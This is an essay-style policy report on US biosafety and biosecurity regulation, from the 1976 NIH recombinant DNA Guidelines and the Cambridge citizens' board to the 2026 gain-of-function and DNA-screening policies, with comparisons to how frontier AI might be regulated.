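The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the proposals into detailed Guidelines. It issued them on 23 June 1976 to govern the research it supported, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The National Library of Medicine describes P1 as a laboratory with standard equipment and P4 as one specially designed for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens, where researchers wore protective gear such as full-body suits. For some experiments,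 a laboratory could choose between stricter physical containment and a weaker organism.

Nobody had measured the risks behind these containment levels. The Guidelines generally required more containment when the DNA came from species closely related to humans, which was a reasonable guess. NIH could revise the Guidelines fairly easily because they weren't a statute. It issued a new version in January 1979 and loosened the rules repeatedly as experience accumulated without a known disaster.

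Each university also had to set up a biosafety committee to review its researchers' plans. These committees knew the laboratories and could apply the rules without a large federal inspectorate, but their members often worked for the institution whose research they were judging.

### Who fell outside the Guidelines

NIH enforced the Guidelines through its grants. In 1981, for example, it withdrew some funding from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the necessary approvals. Losing funding is a severe penalty for an academic scientist, and officials can impose it without going to court.

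The threat of losing grants does not affect a company that has none. Other federal agencies later adopted the NIH Guidelines for research they funded, but bills in Congress to cover private research failed in the late 1970s, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Companies could voluntarily submit their work to NIH for review.

The Guidelines are still, in NIH's words, a "term and condition of award". They apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules, so a laboratory can work with a natural pathogen without coming under them. In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified organisms that cause human disease (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The comment period closed on 19 October. The replacement would still bind only institutions with NIH support.

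The system is well ahead of AI regulation in accident reporting. Universities have fairly exact instructions about which accidents to report. They must currently report significant problems within 30 days and some exposures immediately, according to a comparison of the current and proposed rules published by NIH (2026). In the two highest-security types of laboratory, they must report even potential exposures immediately. The public can obtain the reports under freedom of information law, unlike AI developers' incident reports in California.

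### The Cambridge citizens' board

On the day NIH issued the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about plans for recombinant DNA research at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the hearing opened with high school students singing "This Land is Your Land". Professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then testified. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research.

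At a second meeting in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked for a citizens' board to study the hazards.

Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this because he thought it would create antagonism, and instead appointed people with no experience of biology research. The board had nine members according to Science for the People, and seven according to Cambridge Day. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, an urban development scholar and a physician.

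The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board met twice a week for four months, or about 35 times. It worked like a jury and heard both sides. *DNA There Is Time to Think* (The Harvard Crimson, 1976), published while the board was still deliberating, reported that supporters of the research emphasised its potential benefits. Opponents feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and doubted that scientists should settle the question themselves. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters had the more polished argument and the existing data favoured them.

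In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH Guidelines and some extra conditions. The Harvard biologists Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it, both praised the board. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that it had done a "highly successful job educating itself".

The council adopted the board's eight recommendations in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous, with even Vellucci in favour. The ordinance text held by the Cambridge City Council required institutions to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train all laboratory staff. The board had also asked for weakened organisms in P3 experiments and checks on whether those organisms survived in the people working with them.

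The city committee had to work out what supervision meant in practice, and ten months later its members were still asking the former board how to monitor the research (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council called the board back in 1980 to consider commercial manufacturing. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so local regulation evidently didn't drive the industry away.

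### What the board did and didn't have to know

The Cambridge case is good evidence that people without technical training can write sensible rules for a technical hazard. Their most important contribution was to widen the rules' legal reach. The NIH Guidelines covered only researchers with certain grants, while the Cambridge ordinance covered institutions in the city that proposed to use recombinant DNA, whoever paid for the work. It took no technical expertise to see that a private laboratory's bacteria were no safer than a university's.

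However, the board chose among expert proposals, which is much easier than inventing a containment system. It started from the Guidelines, which experts had spent more than a year preparing, and The Harvard Crimson reported that the board took its extra conditions from other groups that had studied the research.

The board also had advantages that few AI regulators have. The moratorium stopped the riskiest work while the board studied the issue. Qualified scientists argued both for and against the research, and most of the relevant facts were public. A citizens' board on frontier AI could find equally qualified critics, but they would often not be able to see the company's test results.

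The outcome also does not prove that the board would have recognised a serious danger. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than many had feared, so the research would probably have gone well under weaker rules too. The board's work is easier to judge by its procedure than by the lack of accidents.

### Lists of dangerous organisms

A list is probably the simplest way to regulate pathogens. The US Select Agent Program lists several dozen organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Congress required controls on transfers in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. It extended the controls to possession in 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax. To keep a listed organism, a laboratory must register, have its staff vetted and accept inspections. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, these rules are law and apply to private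 laboratories as well.

Lists suit a government with limited expertise because specialists assess in advance how dangerous each organism is. An inspector then only has to check whether an organism is on the list and in the inventory. Laboratories also know before they start whether the rules apply to them.

But a list can't include an organism that nobody has discovered or made, so specialists couldn't have listed the virus that causes COVID-19 before the pandemic. In 2021 the government added certain laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and an older relative, which was closer to listing a kind of experiment than an organism. A list also works badly if researchers can transfer a harmful trait to an organism that isn't on it.

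Rules on synthetic DNA had the same weakness. According to Rutgers University's guidance, the 2024 federal rules initially defined a "sequence of concern" mainly as one that matched an organism or toxin the government already regulated. From October 2026, the definition was supposed to extend to sequences from any organism that were known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The broader definition would cover more of the danger, but suppliers would need considerably more biological knowledge to apply it.

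The choice resembles the one between a compute threshold and a test of what a model can do.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers do these experiments to understand which natural viruses might start a pandemic, but critics fear that an accident could start one. The dispute became public in 2011, after two teams altered bird flu viruses to spread between mammals.

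The US government has changed its approach several times since:

| Date | Measure | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause in new federal funding | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Pause ends and a special review begins at the health department | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen |
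| May 2024 | New policy, due to take effect a year later | Specified experiments on a broader list of agents, and enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 suspends funding and orders a new policy | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| July 2026 | Funding ban, with outside review of borderline projects | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society |

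The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. It gave officials time to design the special review, but by early 2023 the health department had considered only three projects. The department saw a project only if the funding agency referred it, and the Government Accountability Office complained in January 2023 that officials had never properly explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. It was therefore hard to tell whether such experiments were rare or whether agencies had failed to refer some of them.

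President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The change is therefore no evidence of whether the 2024 rules worked. NIH issued instructions to researchers on 7 May and again in June. The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) told the university's staff in June that NIH had already rescinded the May instructions.

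The order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write the new policy. They approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and published it eight days later.

### From a list to a judgement

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the earlier "list-based approach" with a "risk-based" one. It covers experiments that could lead to any of seven outcomes, which include making an organism more harmful, helping it spread, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. It bans any experiment that has a "substantial risk" of such an outcome and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment only *could potentially* produce one of the outcomes, a new independent body must review it before it begins.

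The two categories are hard to tell apart. Suppose a scientist thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus spread more easily. She has to decide whether that is a substantial risk, which would rule out federal funding, or only a potential one, which would require a review that should take up to 90 days. The policy gives no figure. It does exclude outcomes that experts would consider possible but "highly unlikely", so she can answer no if the probability is below some unstated level.

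Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, welcomes the change. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* argues that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, also supports the policy. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as combining "complex and subjective" policies into a "single, clear standard".

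Even some scientists who want stricter oversight find the policy unclear. The Chinese news site Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated tighter rules and fears that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads fairly slowly and is treatable.

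Wain-Hobson is right that lists miss things, but the critics have the better argument about clarity. A broad definition needs someone to interpret it consistently, and in July 2026 the body meant to do this didn't exist yet.

### Guidance that didn't arrive

The policy gives different deadlines for the agencies' guidance. Its first section allows 180 days and its fourth allows 120:

| Task | Time allowed | Date |
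|---|---|---|
| Set up the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Issue agency guidance, under section 4 | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Issue agency guidance, under section 1 | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |
| Set up review committees at research institutions | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's expected start, which fits the shorter deadline. A 17 November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy but mentioned no agency guidance. By early December there was no clear public sign of guidance or a working review body. NIH had published a notice about the policy in July and its separate draft on biohazards in August.

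The delay mainly hurts researchers. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review, so a missed deadline keeps projects on hold but has little effect on the agencies. The longer suspension is a precaution if those projects were dangerous, but it may only waste time for a study of tuberculosis antibodies.

### Who checks the answers

Under the July policy, a scientist who applies for federal money must judge her own proposal and state in writing whether it falls into either category. Her institution certifies the answer and the funding agency reviews it. The review body may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, chosen at random, so a wrong "no" has at least a 75% chance of avoiding that audit, though the funding agency might still notice it.

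The penalties partly compensate for this. A researcher who gives a false answer can lose her funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and a violation can also count against her university. Administrators therefore have a strong reason to question doubtful answers, or to discourage any project that might look doubtful.

The ban has the same gap as the NIH Guidelines of 1976. A university that receives federal life sciences money must look for dangerous research in all its laboratories and report any that is privately funded. An institution with no such money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous research would require a new statute.

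### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can also control what researchers buy. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, who can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. The suppliers started this screening themselves. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that leading companies agreed on a common method in 2009 because federal guidance didn't cover their industry.

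The government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. By then, according to the Federal Register (2023), machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench were becoming common, so some researchers no longer had to order every sequence from a supplier. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, and the May 2025 order called for replacing it within 90 days.

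The new version arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. NIST will set the standards and test the screening programs by trying to defeat them.

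This last step improves on self-assessment because testers know which of their own orders are dangerous and can count how many get through. No AI institute has such clear correct answers to check results against when it tests for catastrophic risk.

The policy, which will come fully into force in October 2027, has several weaknesses. Suppliers with only private customers needn't comply. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on a report in *Science*, relays Gronvall's concern that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The biologist Drew Endy adds that NIST has much to do in little time, without assured funding.

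NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, because without it careful companies have to compete with rivals that skip the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, still lists regulatory capture as a risk. She also suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

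### A treaty without inspectors

An alternative might be attractive because the main treaty in this field has no verification system. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but no agency inspects laboratories to enforce it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years.

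From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an addition to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and allow visits to them. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch violators and would put companies' secrets and American biodefence work at risk. Countries are still supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but in many years fewer than half have done so, and nobody systematically checks what they submit.

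The American objection had some merit. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. But inspections could have made a large programme harder to hide. An AI treaty would face the same argument about trade secrets, and its inspectors would also struggle to tell a harmless use from a dangerous one.

### How AI compares

Regulating frontier AI differs from regulating biological research while a model is in training, because a regulator has to find only a few large developers rather than the thousands of laboratories that can modify a microbe. The two become much more alike once a developer releases the model's weights or a thief copies them. Users can then bypass the developer, much as a researcher with a benchtop DNA synthesizer can bypass DNA suppliers.

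Biology and AI both rely heavily on self-assessment, but biology now has more checks on paper, with a certifying institution, a funding agency and a review body with no stake in the result. AI regulators could copy the random audits fairly cheaply. Biology's institutions also have a motive to be careful because they depend on public money, and AI regulators would have more trouble reproducing that motive.

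After Asilomar, the scientists' rules held partly because a few public funders paid for most of the work. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing a grant would have little effect on them. A government could attach safety conditions to its own contracts with AI companies, but a company could give up the contract and keep its other customers.

Suppliers might offer more leverage. Chip makers and cloud companies could check large customers, as DNA suppliers do, although a chip order reveals much less about the buyer's purpose than a DNA sequence does. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the heads of several AI companies have asked the government to make DNA screening mandatory. Mandatory screening would help even if a model's safeguards failed, because a user with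 dangerous instructions would still need the materials. The July policy puts few limits on AI. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, and it sets up a group to monitor the subject.

The Select Agent Program and the Cambridge ordinance show that a government can bind private laboratories by passing a law that applies whether or not they receive grants. But passing such a law is politically difficult even when the industry agrees. In November 2026, both chambers of Congress had bipartisan bills on DNA screening, and NTI hoped the next Congress would combine and pass them.
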